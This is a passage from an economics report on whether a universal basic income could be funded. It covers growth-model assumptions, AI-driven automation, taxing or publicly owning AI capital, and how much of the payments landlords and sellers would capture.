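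The growth figure assumes that the economy starts well below its potential, that nobody works less because of the payment, and that permanently higher deficits do not raise interest rates. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, called these assumptions major. Nikiforos and colleagues state and defend them. In 2016 GDP was 14 percent below the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast ten years earlier, and inflation was low, so they concluded that the economy could produce much more.

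That 14 percent could be slack, or it could be capacity that the country never built after the financial crisis. The model's employment figures don't settle which. The $1,000 payment brings about 4.7 million more people into the labour force and raises the employment rate by 2.1 percentage points, which together put roughly 5 percent more people in work. Output rises by 12.56 percent, so each worker would have to produce about 7 percent more. Workers can produce some of that extra output when workplaces are busier, but the model doesn't describe production, so it can't be used to check how much.

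Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton that the same analysis there gave "just the opposite effect". His group projected that a $500 monthly payment funded by borrowing would leave GDP almost 10 percent lower after fifteen years, and hours worked 7 percent lower. In their model, people who receive the money work less, and government borrowing pushes up interest rates, so companies invest less.

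Sahm, Nuñez and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Model Behavior*, compared these two models with four others by scaling each to a programme worth 0.5 percent of GDP. GDP rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percent in two of the six and fell by 0.2 to 0.4 percent in the other four. They found that the assumptions about behaviour affected the results more than the modelling technique did. The Roosevelt study is the only one of the six in which the economy always has room to grow.

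Penn Wharton's assumption about work is also open to question. Its economists took the largest estimate from a study of Alaska's yearly oil dividend, but the researchers who ran that study concluded that the dividend had no effect on employment and only modestly increased part-time work. Penn Wharton's assumption about slack is closer to present conditions. Prices are still rising and few people are out of work, so the United States in 2026 does not seem to be producing a seventh less than it could. A payment funded by borrowing would probably raise GDP by far less than the Roosevelt figure. Whether it would reduce GDP depends largely on interest rates.

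### Whether automation would create the slack

Automation could create the lasting slack that a permanent payment needs. If laid-off workers can no longer buy what the machines produce, as Ellen Brown fears, a basic income would fill the gap in demand.

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, 2024) tried to find out when this would happen, using a simulation based on Australian data in which capital per worker rises as companies adopt AI. Capital per worker has grown by 1.8 percent a year in the past. If AI raised that rate to 7 percent, they estimate that by 2050 the number of people without enough work would be double the forecast. Disposable income per person would be 26 percent lower, but purchasing power would drop by only 21 percent because AI also makes some goods cheaper.

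They argue that new jobs can make up for lost ones if capital per worker grows slowly. Above a threshold growth rate, purchasing power rises at first and then falls below the forecast, and the economy can enter a self-reinforcing recession. At 11 percent a year, which they equate with AI replacing about a quarter of current work, job creation would have to run at 10.8 times its present rate for the next twenty years to prevent a fall.

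Much of this result comes from how the simulation calculates income. Disposable income depends on how many people have work and what they earn, and a fixed scaling factor stands in for everything else, including investment income. The profits of companies that use AI therefore don't grow as AI takes over more work. In reality, somebody receives the income from whatever AI produces. The simulation shows what happens if that income disappears, which is an extreme case. The threshold may still exist, but the simulation can't locate it because it leaves out spending by the companies' owners.

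*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a more careful argument, based on competition between companies. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI system can do the same job for $30, so a company that switches saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. They would have spent half of the other $70 in this industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven companies share the market equally, the company that switched loses only $5 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $30. Each company therefore automates more than it would if it bore the whole loss.

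Each further job is harder to automate, which limits how much companies automate. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, companies automate 65 percent of their work, although all would earn higher profits at 35 percent. Workers and owners both end up worse off. An agreement to automate less would not solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking it. Better AI increases the excess automation, because each company also hopes to take customers from the others.

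They conclude that a basic income does not fix this. Everyone receives the same payment with or without a job, so it raises the industry's sales by a fixed amount. Replacing one more worker still saves the company $70 and costs it $5 in sales. The payment makes laid-off workers better off but does not reduce layoffs. It could even increase them, because higher profits attract new companies and each company then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Only a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, would make companies stop automating at the right point.

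Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, by the basic-income advocate Scott Santens, accepts the core idea of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper but disputes its conclusion about basic income. That conclusion is narrower than the headline, since Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that it is not a verdict on every basic income design and regard the payment as a useful complement to the tax. Even if a basic income didn't prevent layoffs, it could still support spending after them.

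However, the model provides little support for the claim that the payment funds itself. In its basic version, each company produces a fixed amount, so extra demand raises prices but not output. The laid-off workers are idle, but the model has no way for the payment to put them back to work.

Automation could leave the economy permanently short of demand, depending on what owners do with their profits. If they spend them, or use them to build more data centres and robots, the money becomes someone's income. If they save more than companies want to borrow, lower interest rates can close the gap until rates reach zero. A lasting shortage requires both heavy saving and interest rates that cannot fall far enough. That could happen if a small group received most of the income, but automation alone would not necessarily cause it.

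The shortage would also have to be very large. For a payment of 11 percent of GDP to pay for itself by putting idle resources to work, the economy would have to be producing only about 73 percent of what it could. That gap is similar to the fall in American output between 1929 and 1933, and it would have to last as long as the payments did. A gap of 10 percent would be a good reason to make payments of some kind, but closing it would bring in only about 3 percent of GDP in tax, a little over a quarter of the cost of this one.

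Automation would also shrink the later rounds of spending. Suppose workers spend 90 percent of extra income after tax and owners spend 30 percent, the two ends of the range that Nikiforos and colleagues assume. Recipients spend $90 of a $100 payment, and that $90 becomes wages and profits. If 60 percent of it goes to workers, the treasury eventually recovers about $50. If automation cuts the workers' share to 20 percent, the treasury recovers about $38, because more of the money goes to owners, who save most of it after tax. It would recover even less if the government kept taxing profits more lightly than wages.

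## The view that the profits of automation must be taxed or publicly owned

People who hold this view think automation could make a basic income affordable, but only if the government taxes the owners of machines and software or owns some of the machines and software itself. The argument depends on owners receiving a large income from automation and on the government being able to collect enough of it, not on idle workers or new money.

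### Nayebi's threshold

The 11 percent yardstick comes from a model by Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The economy in the model consists of many tasks. Capital (machines, software and computing power) does some of them and people do the rest. The government collects part of what capital earns:

**revenue, as a share of GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × R**

R is capital's share of national income, Θ (theta) is the public share of that income, and c is the part that operating costs absorb. Capital's share depends on γ (gamma), which measures AI's productivity on the automated tasks and equals 1 before AI:

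**R = (γ × α)^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ)**

Setting the revenue equal to b, the cost of the payment, and solving for γ gives the threshold that AI's productivity has to reach:

**threshold γ = (1/α) × [ b / (Θ × (1 − c) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ)) ]^σ**

| Symbol | Meaning | US value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the payment, as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public share of capital income, from the effective federal corporate tax rate | 0.145 |
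| c | Share of AI income that computing, energy, safety and compliance absorb | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily one task can replace another | 0.66 |
| A | General efficiency of the economy (2017 = 1) | 1.07 |
| κ | Capital stock, in years of GDP | 3.3 |

With these values and γ at 1, capital receives about 14 percent of national income. The government keeps 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent, of that, which is worth 0.8 percent of GDP. The payment costs about 13.5 times as much. Capital's share rises in proportion to γ^(1/σ), so γ has to reach 13.5^0.66, or 5.6. AI would then be 5.6 times as productive on automated tasks as earlier automation was. With different operating costs, the threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6.

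Raising the public share from about 15 to 33 percent lowers the threshold to 3.2. Further increases have less effect, and complete public ownership would lower it only to about 1.6. Nayebi therefore argues that governments should aim for a moderate public share and start early, before companies settle where they book their profits.

The threshold for a smaller payment follows from a scaling rule:

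**threshold for b = threshold for 0.11 × (b / 0.11)^σ**

A payment of 5 percent of GDP, or about $5,500 a year for each American adult, lowers the threshold from 5.6 to 3.3. With a one-third public share, the threshold falls from 3.2 to 1.9.

### Why AI progress alone would not reach it

The formula does not limit capital income to 100 percent of GDP, although capital cannot receive more than that. If the government keeps 5.8 cents of each dollar that capital earns, a payment of 11 percent of GDP requires capital income of 190 percent of GDP. Even if capital received all of GDP, the government would collect only 5.8 percent of it. At the present American public share, no improvement in AI could fund the payment in this model.

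Nayebi also calculated thresholds for other countries, using published company tax rates as rough stand-ins for the public share. The last column adds the capital income that each threshold implies.

| Tax rate used | Public share | Threshold γ | Capital income needed, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9.0% | 7.7 | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| Singapore | 17.0% | 5.0 | 162% |
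| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 | 133% |
| Norway | 22.0% | 4.2 | 125% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 | 93% |
| One-third benchmark | 33.0% | 3.2 | 83% |

Only the last two rows are possible, and both require owners to receive nearly all income. The 5 percent payment requires capital income of 86 percent of GDP at the American public share, or 38 percent if the public share is one-third. Capital already earns close to 38 percent of GDP, so a modest payment with a higher public share is the only realistic case.

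The parameter γ is also a poor measure of AI progress. Nayebi uses it to multiply the weight of the automated tasks, not the amount that machines can do. When σ is below one, a higher γ therefore reduces output, because the same machines have more work to do. With equal amounts of capital and labour, doubling γ cuts output by about 65 percent. Nayebi rejected the more usual method, which multiplies capital itself, because it would make AI matter less when tasks are hard to substitute. But that weaker effect may be correct. Under the usual method, doubling AI's productivity would cut capital's share from 14 to about 10 percent, and the tax base would shrink relative to the economy.

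Suppose, for example, that a medical scan requires both $50 of machine work and $50 of a doctor's time. If AI cuts the cost of the machine work to $10, the machine's share of the bill falls from 50 to 17 percent. Most of the money then goes to the doctor, because the doctor's time is the scarce input.

Growiec and colleagues reach a similar result for the whole economy. As long as human work remains the bottleneck, the share of income going to AI software eventually falls towards zero, while capital as a whole, including computing hardware and robots, keeps a stable share. Capital's share rises towards 100 percent only under full automation. The tax base therefore becomes very large when wages nearly disappear.

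Nayebi assumes a fixed set of tasks, with no new jobs for people, and calls the model a conservative stress test. It is conservative about how many people would need support, but leaving out new jobs makes capital's income look larger, because those jobs would raise the share of income going to wages. If machines could do 84 percent of tasks instead of 42, the threshold would halve to 2.8, but capital would still have to earn 190 percent of GDP at the American public share.

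The 60 percent operating cost makes the payment harder to fund. Nayebi based it on estimates of OpenAI's margins and applied it to all the capital in the model. But an AI company's spending on chips and electricity becomes other companies' sales, and the government can tax their profits too. If this cost were zero, capital would need to receive 76 percent of income at the American public share, which is at least possible.

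### The tax rate on capital that would be needed

The formula also ignores the taxes that wages bring in now. The example from earlier, with a tax rate of 35 percent on wages and 22.5 percent on capital income, allows a fuller calculation. Suppose the government goes on spending 30 percent of GDP on everything else, adds a payment of 11 percent, and leaves the wage tax alone:

| Capital's share of income | Revenue at existing rates, % of GDP | Tax rate on capital needed |
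|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 22.5% | 41.0% |

The required rate is about twice the present one in every row. Automation lowers it only from 50 to 41 percent, because most of the extra tax from capital replaces lost tax on wages. If output also grew by 37 percent and the payment stayed fixed in real terms, the rate needed with an 80 percent capital share would be about 39 percent. These rates assume that owners do not invest less or move their money abroad in response.

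This supports the central claim that growth in capital income does not fund a basic income unless the government takes a larger share of that income. Nayebi is right about this, although the threshold is unreliable.

### Cheap goods or taxable profits

Automation can reach the public through lower prices as well as through payments, and competition between companies decides which. Suppose a legal service costs $100 when a person provides it, and AI can provide it for $30. One household buys two a year and another buys ten, so AI saves $840 in total. This table shows who gets the $840 if the government shares any tax equally between the two households:

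| | Household buying 2 | Household buying 10 | Company owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, price $30 | $140 | $700 | $0 |
| One supplier, price $100, 14.5% profit tax | $61 | $61 | $718 |
| One supplier, price $100, 33% profit tax | $139 | $139 | $563 |
| Many suppliers, price $65 including a $35 tax | $280 | $560 | $0 |

Competition benefits people more the more they spend. A single supplier makes a large profit that the government can tax, but a household does better than under competition only if the public's share of that profit exceeds the household's purchases as a fraction of the average household's. The small buyer buys two units and the average household buys six, so the small buyer gains only if the public share is above a third. At a public share of 14.5 percent, almost everyone would be better off with the lower prices under competition.

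Nayebi finds that a basic income is easier to fund when fewer companies supply AI. In the model, AI suppliers' pure profit, as a share of output, is the sum of their squared market shares divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one percent). With an elasticity of 1, the threshold is about 3.4 for one supplier, 4.5 for two and 5.4 for ten equal suppliers, compared with 5.6 under full competition. But an elasticity of 1 makes a monopolist's profit equal to the economy's entire output, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Nayebi advises strengthening public claims on AI income while opening the market, because a monopoly can lock customers in and shut out rivals.

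Concentration can also shrink the tax base. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a government that taxes workers whose skills AI complements to support workers whom AI replaces. In the model, a monopolist's higher prices reduce what the first group earns, so the wage tax has to be higher than under competition. A profit tax could fund the support alone only if the monopoly profit covered its whole cost. Monopoly looks better for the budget in Nayebi's analysis because it counts only the revenue from capital.

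A government can also let prices fall and tax spending, as in the last row of the table. This gives the small buyer $280, twice as much as competition alone, and requires no monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labour. Competition shrinks this tax base only a little, because people spend the money they save on other things. The trade-off between cheap goods and public revenue is therefore mostly a problem for governments that rely on taxing profits.

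In *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, the blogger elsiejang1 proposes a way to share the gains without a new tax. The central bank would keep total spending on a steady path and let prices fall as productivity rises, so that everyone gains through cheaper goods. But someone who has lost a job and has no savings would gain almost nothing.

### What AI companies and their economists propose

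In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out conditions for a basic income. He recommends starting with better data on lost jobs, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid work, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. Long-term income support would follow if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. The government could fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and could also give people capital accounts. Anthropic's own policy framework follows the same order. Under it, the government would expand unemployment insurance if unemployment reached 10 percent. If unemployment rose to unprecedented levels, the government would add new taxes and possibly a basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity, though Anthropic is less sure which policies would be right in that case.

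Amodei also expects fast growth to "create the tax base for shared prosperity", but it would do so only where tax law covers the new income. Owners usually pay capital gains tax when they sell, and many do not sell. Suppose AI raised the value of shares by $10 trillion in a year, owners sold enough to realise a quarter of the gain, and the government added 10 percentage points to the tax rate. The increase would raise $250 billion, about 8 percent of the annual cost of the $12,000 payment, and nothing in a year when share prices fell. A tax on company profits would be steadier, but "relevant companies" would have to include far more than AI developers, since competition could pass much of AI's value on to the businesses that use it.

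Anthropic has also committed $200 million in connection with job displacement, though Fortune (2026) found few details. That would cover the $12,000 payments for about half an hour, so it could not replace the taxes.

In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed paying everyone from a tax on company and land values. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own. He now favours giving each person a stake in AI's output through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". People who sold their computing power would receive a cash income that rose and fell with its price. That would protect them if computing power became the scarcest input, as Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation, but not if it became cheap.

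Economists at Google DeepMind recommend beginning with a negative income tax, a cheaper-looking design. *Economic Policy for AGI*, the research paper that makes this recommendation, covers 24 policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across all kinds of thinking. In a shorter essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies by their effects on welfare and on people's control over their lives, their practicality, and how well they would hold up in different futures. The essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

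Like the income-tested payment in the three-household example, a negative income tax has a smaller budget than a basic income but the same net cost. The researchers chose it using an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so the ranking depends on how well those agents judged the policies.

Politicians have proposed public ownership too. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns. He presents it partly as an answer to the growing opposition to data centres.

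### Taxing companies or owning them

To replace the tax, a fund would have to pay out 11 percent of GDP a year. If it earned 5 percent a year after inflation and paid out all of it, it would need assets worth 2.2 years of GDP, or about $64 trillion for the United States. Singapore's government may spend at most half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves, and under that rule the fund would have to be twice as big. If GDP grew by 2 percent a year and the government put in 3 percent of GDP annually, the fund would reach 2.2 years of GDP in about 40 years.

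The government also has to acquire the assets. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, but states don't already own a comparable AI asset. If the government buys shares at market prices, it pays for the profits that investors already expect, and gains only if AI does better than that. If it borrows to buy the shares, it earns the difference between their return and the interest on the debt, and taxpayers bear the losses in a crash. If that difference were 3 percentage points, the fund would need assets worth 3.7 years of GDP. Taking shares without paying for them is a tax on their current owners. Growiec and colleagues describe one such plan, by Garman, in which large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone.

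Ownership still has advantages over a yearly tax on profits. A fund works as insurance, because it pays most if AI makes owners rich while wages fall. Growiec and colleagues compare a basic income funded by capital taxes with universal basic capital, which gives each person a share of capital income that they cannot sell. Both could produce the same after-tax incomes, but universal basic capital gives owners less reason to move profits abroad. Its payments also rise automatically with capital income, so they don't depend on a rule that owners could lobby to weaken.

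Trammell and Ho (2026) explain in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a government can tax only companies that do business in its territory, while a public fund that owns shares receives dividends wherever the companies move. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares directly, so they receive the dividends and vote the shares themselves. That could matter if people whose work no longer had much value also lost political influence, and the state stopped paying them. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people. People could also use a cash income to buy shares, although many might save too little or invest badly.

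*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and price their services.) A company cannot escape the tax by moving its headquarters, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Growiec and colleagues agree that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. They expect it to become irrelevant later, as income shifts from software to the computing hardware and robots that run it. A token tax could therefore help to fund a basic income in the early years of automation, but a permanent one would need a broader tax on capital or a tax on spending.

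## The view that landlords and sellers take the payments

A tax on capital or on spending could raise the money for a basic income, but recipients would gain little if their landlords and shops then charged them more. Economists made this argument about inventions and higher wages long before anyone applied it to a basic income. The oldest version of the argument is about farmland.

### From Ricardo to the Georgists

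In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo explained in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* why farmers pay rent for land. Suppose the same work and equipment produce 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) on the best land, 90 on the next best and 80 on the worst. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. Once a growing population needs the second grade too, a farmer can get 90 quarters there rent-free, so he will pay up to 10 quarters to farm the best land instead. When the third grade comes into use, rent is 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second grade, though the landlords did nothing to cause the increase. A plot's rent depends on how much more it produces than the worst land in use.

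The American journalist Henry George turned this into a theory of poverty in his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*, arguing that rent grows even faster than productive power and so holds wages down. In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, George reasons that every labour-saving invention lets people produce more, that people always want more, and that almost everything they want takes land. He describes a man who once boiled his own beans but, after growing rich, needed at least a thousand times as much land to supply his wants. The extra demand pushes production onto worse land, which raises the rent of better land. George concludes that if machines ever did all the work, wages and interest would fall to nothing and "rent would take everything".

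Ricardo was more cautious. In one example, four equal investments in farming yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, and total rent is 60. If an improvement adds 25 quarters to each, total rent is still 60, because the differences between the yields have not changed. If people want no more corn than before, farmers drop the worst investment and rent falls to 30. Ricardo expected rent to recover only once the population had grown, whereas George thought people's growing wants would raise it even without population growth. They disagreed about how much of any extra income people spend on things that need land, and that share also determines how much of a basic income landlords could take.

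Winston Churchill (1909), then a Liberal minister, described a London example in *Land for the People*. Workers living south of the Thames had to pay a penny toll to cross a bridge. He said that when the authorities abolished the toll, the workers saved sixpence a week, but rents on the south side soon rose by about as much. This is a politician's anecdote, but it is plausible because only people who lived near the bridge benefited.

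Georgists now apply the argument to Elon Musk's plan. In *What Would Henry George Say?*, an article from the Henry George School, Dramé (2026) accepts that robots could hold down the price of anything producers can make more of, but argues that they could not hold down the price of land. Dramé does not oppose the payments, and George wanted to pay citizens a dividend out of rising land values.

For a basic income, the argument runs as follows:

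1. Everyone has to live somewhere, so nobody can refuse to pay for housing.
2. The land in places where people want to live is fixed, and owners add homes to it slowly.
3. People use some of any extra income to compete for a better or better-placed home.
4. Everyone receives the payment, so everyone can bid more and nobody gets ahead.
5. Rents therefore rise until tenants are living in the same homes and landlords have the money.

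This view is most convincing where there are too few homes. Suppose a town has 100 identical flats and 101 families, each with $1,500 a month and a need for $500 of food and other essentials. No family wants to be the one without a home, so each bids up to $1,000, and that becomes the rent. If the government gives every family $1,000 a month, the rent rises to $2,000 and the landlords take the whole payment. With 99 families, one flat would stand empty and its owner would cut the rent to fill it. Competition would then keep rents near the cost of running a flat, with or without the payment.

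The first four premises are roughly true in many cities, but the fifth follows from them only if nobody in the town can build another flat, share one or leave.

### How much landlords would capture

The usual supply-and-demand model of housing, which Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, set out in full, gives a first approximation:

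**rise in housing rents = (income elasticity × income growth) / (supply elasticity + price elasticity of demand)**

The income elasticity is the percentage increase in the housing people want when their income rises by one percent, and the price elasticity of demand measures how much they cut back when rents rise.

Suppose a payment adds 10 percent to tenants' incomes and rent takes 30 percent of income. If housing demand has an income elasticity of 0.7 and a price elasticity of 0.5, tenants want 7 percent more housing at current rents. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, rents rise by 7 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 7 percent. The same home costs tenants an extra 2.1 percent of their original income, which is 21 percent of the payment.

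| Supply elasticity | Rise in rents | Extra cost of the same home, % of income | Share of payment captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 14% | 4.2% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 8% |

The size of the payment cancels out, which leaves a simpler formula:

**share captured = (rent share × income elasticity) / (supply elasticity + price elasticity of demand)**

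Howard and Liebersohn (2025), in *How Regional Inequality and Migration Drive Housing Prices and Rents*, cite recent estimates of 0.3 to 0.5 for the average American elasticity of housing supply, while Louie and colleagues find around one over twenty years. Those figures imply that landlords would capture between 14 and 26 percent of the payments. The share would start higher, because building takes time, and then fall. *From Workplace to Residence* (2022), a study of American minimum wage increases, estimates that landlords received about 10 cents of each extra dollar.

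Poorer tenants would lose a larger share of the payment than average. A tenant who spends half her income on rent would lose 35 percent of the payment at a supply elasticity of 0.5, and 70 percent if supply were fixed.

The income elasticity is the least certain of these numbers. Finlay and Williams (2023), in *Housing Demand, Inequality, and Spatial Sorting*, estimate an elasticity below one, meaning that housing's share of spending falls as households spend more. RAND's *Income Elasticity of Housing Demand*, which used data from a housing-assistance experiment at two American sites, puts it at 0.19 for renters and 0.45 for owners. At 0.19, landlords would capture 6 percent of the payment instead of 21 percent.

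### What full capture would require

In the worked example, rents would have to rise by a third for landlords to take the whole payment. A tenant could then afford the same flat and the same amount of everything else as before. But housing would be more expensive relative to other things, so some tenants would take a smaller flat or a flatmate and keep the difference. This would leave space empty, and rents would fall back. Landlords can therefore capture the whole payment only if supply is completely fixed and no tenant would economise on housing.

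Under the formula, landlords take the whole payment only if the two elasticities in the denominator add up to 0.21, and more than half of it only if they add up to less than 0.42. In the example, demand alone contributes 0.5. Sums this low are most likely for tenants who already live in the smallest rooms the law allows and cannot give up any more space, so the argument is strongest for the poorest tenants in the cities with the tightest housing markets.

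Long-run spending figures also count against full capture. Murray (2025) reports in *Why doesn't the share of income spent on housing rent decline* that rent took 6.1 percent of spending in the surveys behind Australia's consumer price index in 1948 and 6.6 percent in 2025, although Australians had become much richer. Clothing's share fell from 20.3 to 3.3 percent over the same period. Rent has therefore kept pace with incomes, unlike spending on clothing, but landlords have not taken the whole increase in income. If people always spend a constant share of income on housing, both demand elasticities are 1, and landlords would capture 30 percent of the payment with fixed supply and 20 percent at a supply elasticity of 0.5.

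### Taxes reduce demand as well

Widerquist (2023), in *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?*, objects to the fourth premise. He argues that when new taxes pay for the basic income, only net recipients can bid more for housing, so demand rises where they live and falls where net payers live.

The three households from the start of the report make it possible to test this. Each receives $12,000, and a 20 percent tax leaves the poorest $8,000 better off, the middle one unchanged and the richest $8,000 worse off. Suppose they all rent, and spend 50, 30 and 20 percent of their incomes on it. With an income elasticity of 0.7 and supply and price elasticities of 0.5, their yearly rents would change roughly as follows:

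| | $20,000 household | $60,000 household | $100,000 household | Landlords' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new taxes, separate neighbourhoods | +$4,200 | +$2,520 | +$1,680 | $8,400 |
| New taxes, separate neighbourhoods | +$2,800 | $0 | −$1,120 | $1,680 |
| New taxes, one shared housing market | +$350 | +$630 | +$700 | $1,680 |

The taxes cut the landlords' gain by four-fifths. Landlords still gain because the poorest household spends 35 cents of each extra dollar on housing, while the richest cuts its housing spending by only 14 cents for each dollar it loses.

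Widerquist is right about the total, but how much the poorest household keeps depends on where it can live. If it competes for homes only with other poor households, it loses 35 percent of its $8,000 gain. If all three households compete for the same homes, it loses about 4 percent. Real cities lie between these cases, because a landlord cannot quickly turn a large suburban house into three cheap flats. Widerquist accepts that landlords would capture some of the money, and wants looser zoning rules and a tax on land value alongside the payment.

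He also expects taxes on the richest people to reduce their investment in property. This would lower property prices more than rents. An investor who buys a flat and lets it out adds to the demand for buying homes but not for renting them, so rents would fall only if investors had been keeping homes empty.

A payment that relies on borrowing or newly created money gets no help from this reply, since nobody's spending power falls.

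### The freedom to move somewhere cheaper

A national basic income would follow people wherever they moved, whereas Churchill's workers could keep the sixpence only by living near the bridge. Scott Santens argues in *The Land Dividend* that this would force landlords in expensive cities to compete with landlords in cheap ones. He compares it with the spread of remote work during the pandemic, when rents fell in the densest areas.

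He adds that rents rose in the cheaper places around them. Howard and Liebersohn (2021), in *Why is the Rent So Darn High?*, model this by assuming that "everyone must live somewhere", so a tenant who leaves one city adds to demand in another. Moving lowers the average rent only when people leave places where building is hard for places where it is easy.

Suppose two cities are the same size, one with a fixed housing supply and the other with a supply elasticity of 2, and everyone receives the 10 percent payment from the worked example. If nobody can move, rents rise by 14 percent in the first city and 2.8 percent in the second, and landlords capture 25 percent of the payments on average. If people can move freely, nearly 5 percent of the first city's residents leave for the second, rents rise by 4.7 percent in both, and the landlords' share falls to 14 percent. Tenants in the first city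 are better off than if nobody could move, while tenants in the second pay higher rents.

Over long periods, Americans seem to move enough for this to matter. Howard and Liebersohn found that from 2000 to 2018 a given rise in income raised rents by about the same amount whether or not a city was hard to build in. They conclude that people move until rents offset the difference in wages. Louie and colleagues found the same pattern in house prices, rents and the number of homes, but they suspect that supply elasticities hardly differ between cities or that the usual measures fail to detect the differences. Furth and Wiebe, among others, dispute their method. For a national payment, it matters little which explanation is right. If both cities had a supply elasticity of 1, rents would rise by 4.7 percent in each without anyone moving.

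Most people also cannot move freely. A payment of $1,000 a month does not replace a salary, so workers still have to live near their jobs. The payment gives pensioners, carers and people who work remotely more freedom to move.

Another reply, based on Ricardo's arithmetic, is that rents depend on the differences between places, so a basic income that adds the same amount everywhere should leave them unchanged. This assumes that people do not value a good location more highly when they have more money. But a family with $20,000 might pay an extra $1,000 a year to live near a good school, and $1,500 if it had $32,000. When every family can bid more for the same few streets, the gap in rent between good and bad locations widens. Murray describes location as a matter of status, which money cannot create more of because a better address for one family means a worse one for another.

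### Better homes and dearer homes

Tenants who receive a payment may spend more on housing because their rent has gone up or because they have moved somewhere nicer. In the worked example with a supply elasticity of 0.5, rents rise by 7 percent and people occupy 3.5 percent more housing, so spending on housing rises by about 10.5 percent. Tenants spend an extra 32 cents on housing for each dollar of the payment, of which 21 cents is capture and 11 cents buys more space or better quality. Comparing tenants' rent bills before and after the payment, without checking whether they had moved or their homes had improved, would overstate capture by half.

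Evidence on house prices weakens this reply, because it suggests that "better" often means in a better location. Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026), in *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand*, found that American house prices grew about one-for-one with average income from 1975 to 2024. Across 321 metropolitan areas, faster growth in average income went with higher prices but hardly any more homes, while the number of homes followed population. They suggest that once households are small, people spend extra income on renovating or on moving to a more attractive area.

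A tenant whose home is renovated gets something new for the money. So does a tenant who moves to a better area, but if everyone in a city tries to do that, most end up paying more to stay where they are. House prices can also rise faster than rents, because buyers pay for expected future rents as well as current ones. The one-for-one figure is therefore better evidence of how much homeowners gain than of how much tenants would lose.

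### Shops and other sellers

The capture formula works for any good, with the share of income spent on that good in place of the rent share. Suppose groceries take 15 percent of income, both demand elasticities are 0.5, and shops can expand easily, with a supply elasticity of 5. Food sellers would then capture about 1.4 percent of a payment.

Competition pushes the price of most things back towards their cost. If hairdressers get busier, they may raise the price of a haircut from $30 to $35. The extra profit attracts new salons until the price just covers costs again, but those costs may have risen, because the salons also compete for premises and staff. If higher rent and wages add $2 to the cost of each haircut, the price settles at $32, and the extra $2 goes to the salon's landlord and staff. Some of the money that shops appear to capture therefore ends up with landowners.

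If the government paid for a basic income with new money and no industry could produce more, all prices would rise together and sellers as a group would capture the whole payment. Landlords would receive 30 percent of it, matching their share of spending. Low-income households would still gain overall, as in the earlier example of newly created money.

A firm without competitors does not necessarily raise its price when its customers have more money. Suppose a village's only pharmacy buys a medicine for $2 a pack. It would sell no packs at $10, and ten more for each dollar it took off the price. Its most profitable price is $6, at which it sells 40 packs. If the payments bring in enough new customers with the same tastes and budgets to double sales at every price, the most profitable price is still $6. If instead the same customers become willing to pay 20 percent more for each pack, the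 most profitable price rises to $7.

Market power makes prices high, but it does not always make them rise more when people have extra income. A monopolist already charges the most profitable price, so a basic income raises that price only if it makes customers willing to pay more. It could easily do that for medicine that people had been skipping because they were short of money. But if the most that anyone would pay rises by $2, a monopoly pharmacy raises its price by $1, while competing landlords with a fixed number of flats would raise their rents by the full $2.

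Louie and colleagues cite work by Watson and Ziv and by Baker documenting that landlords can also have market power. An owner of many flats in one district can leave a few empty to keep the rent on the others higher, so the competitive formula may be wrong in either direction in such markets.

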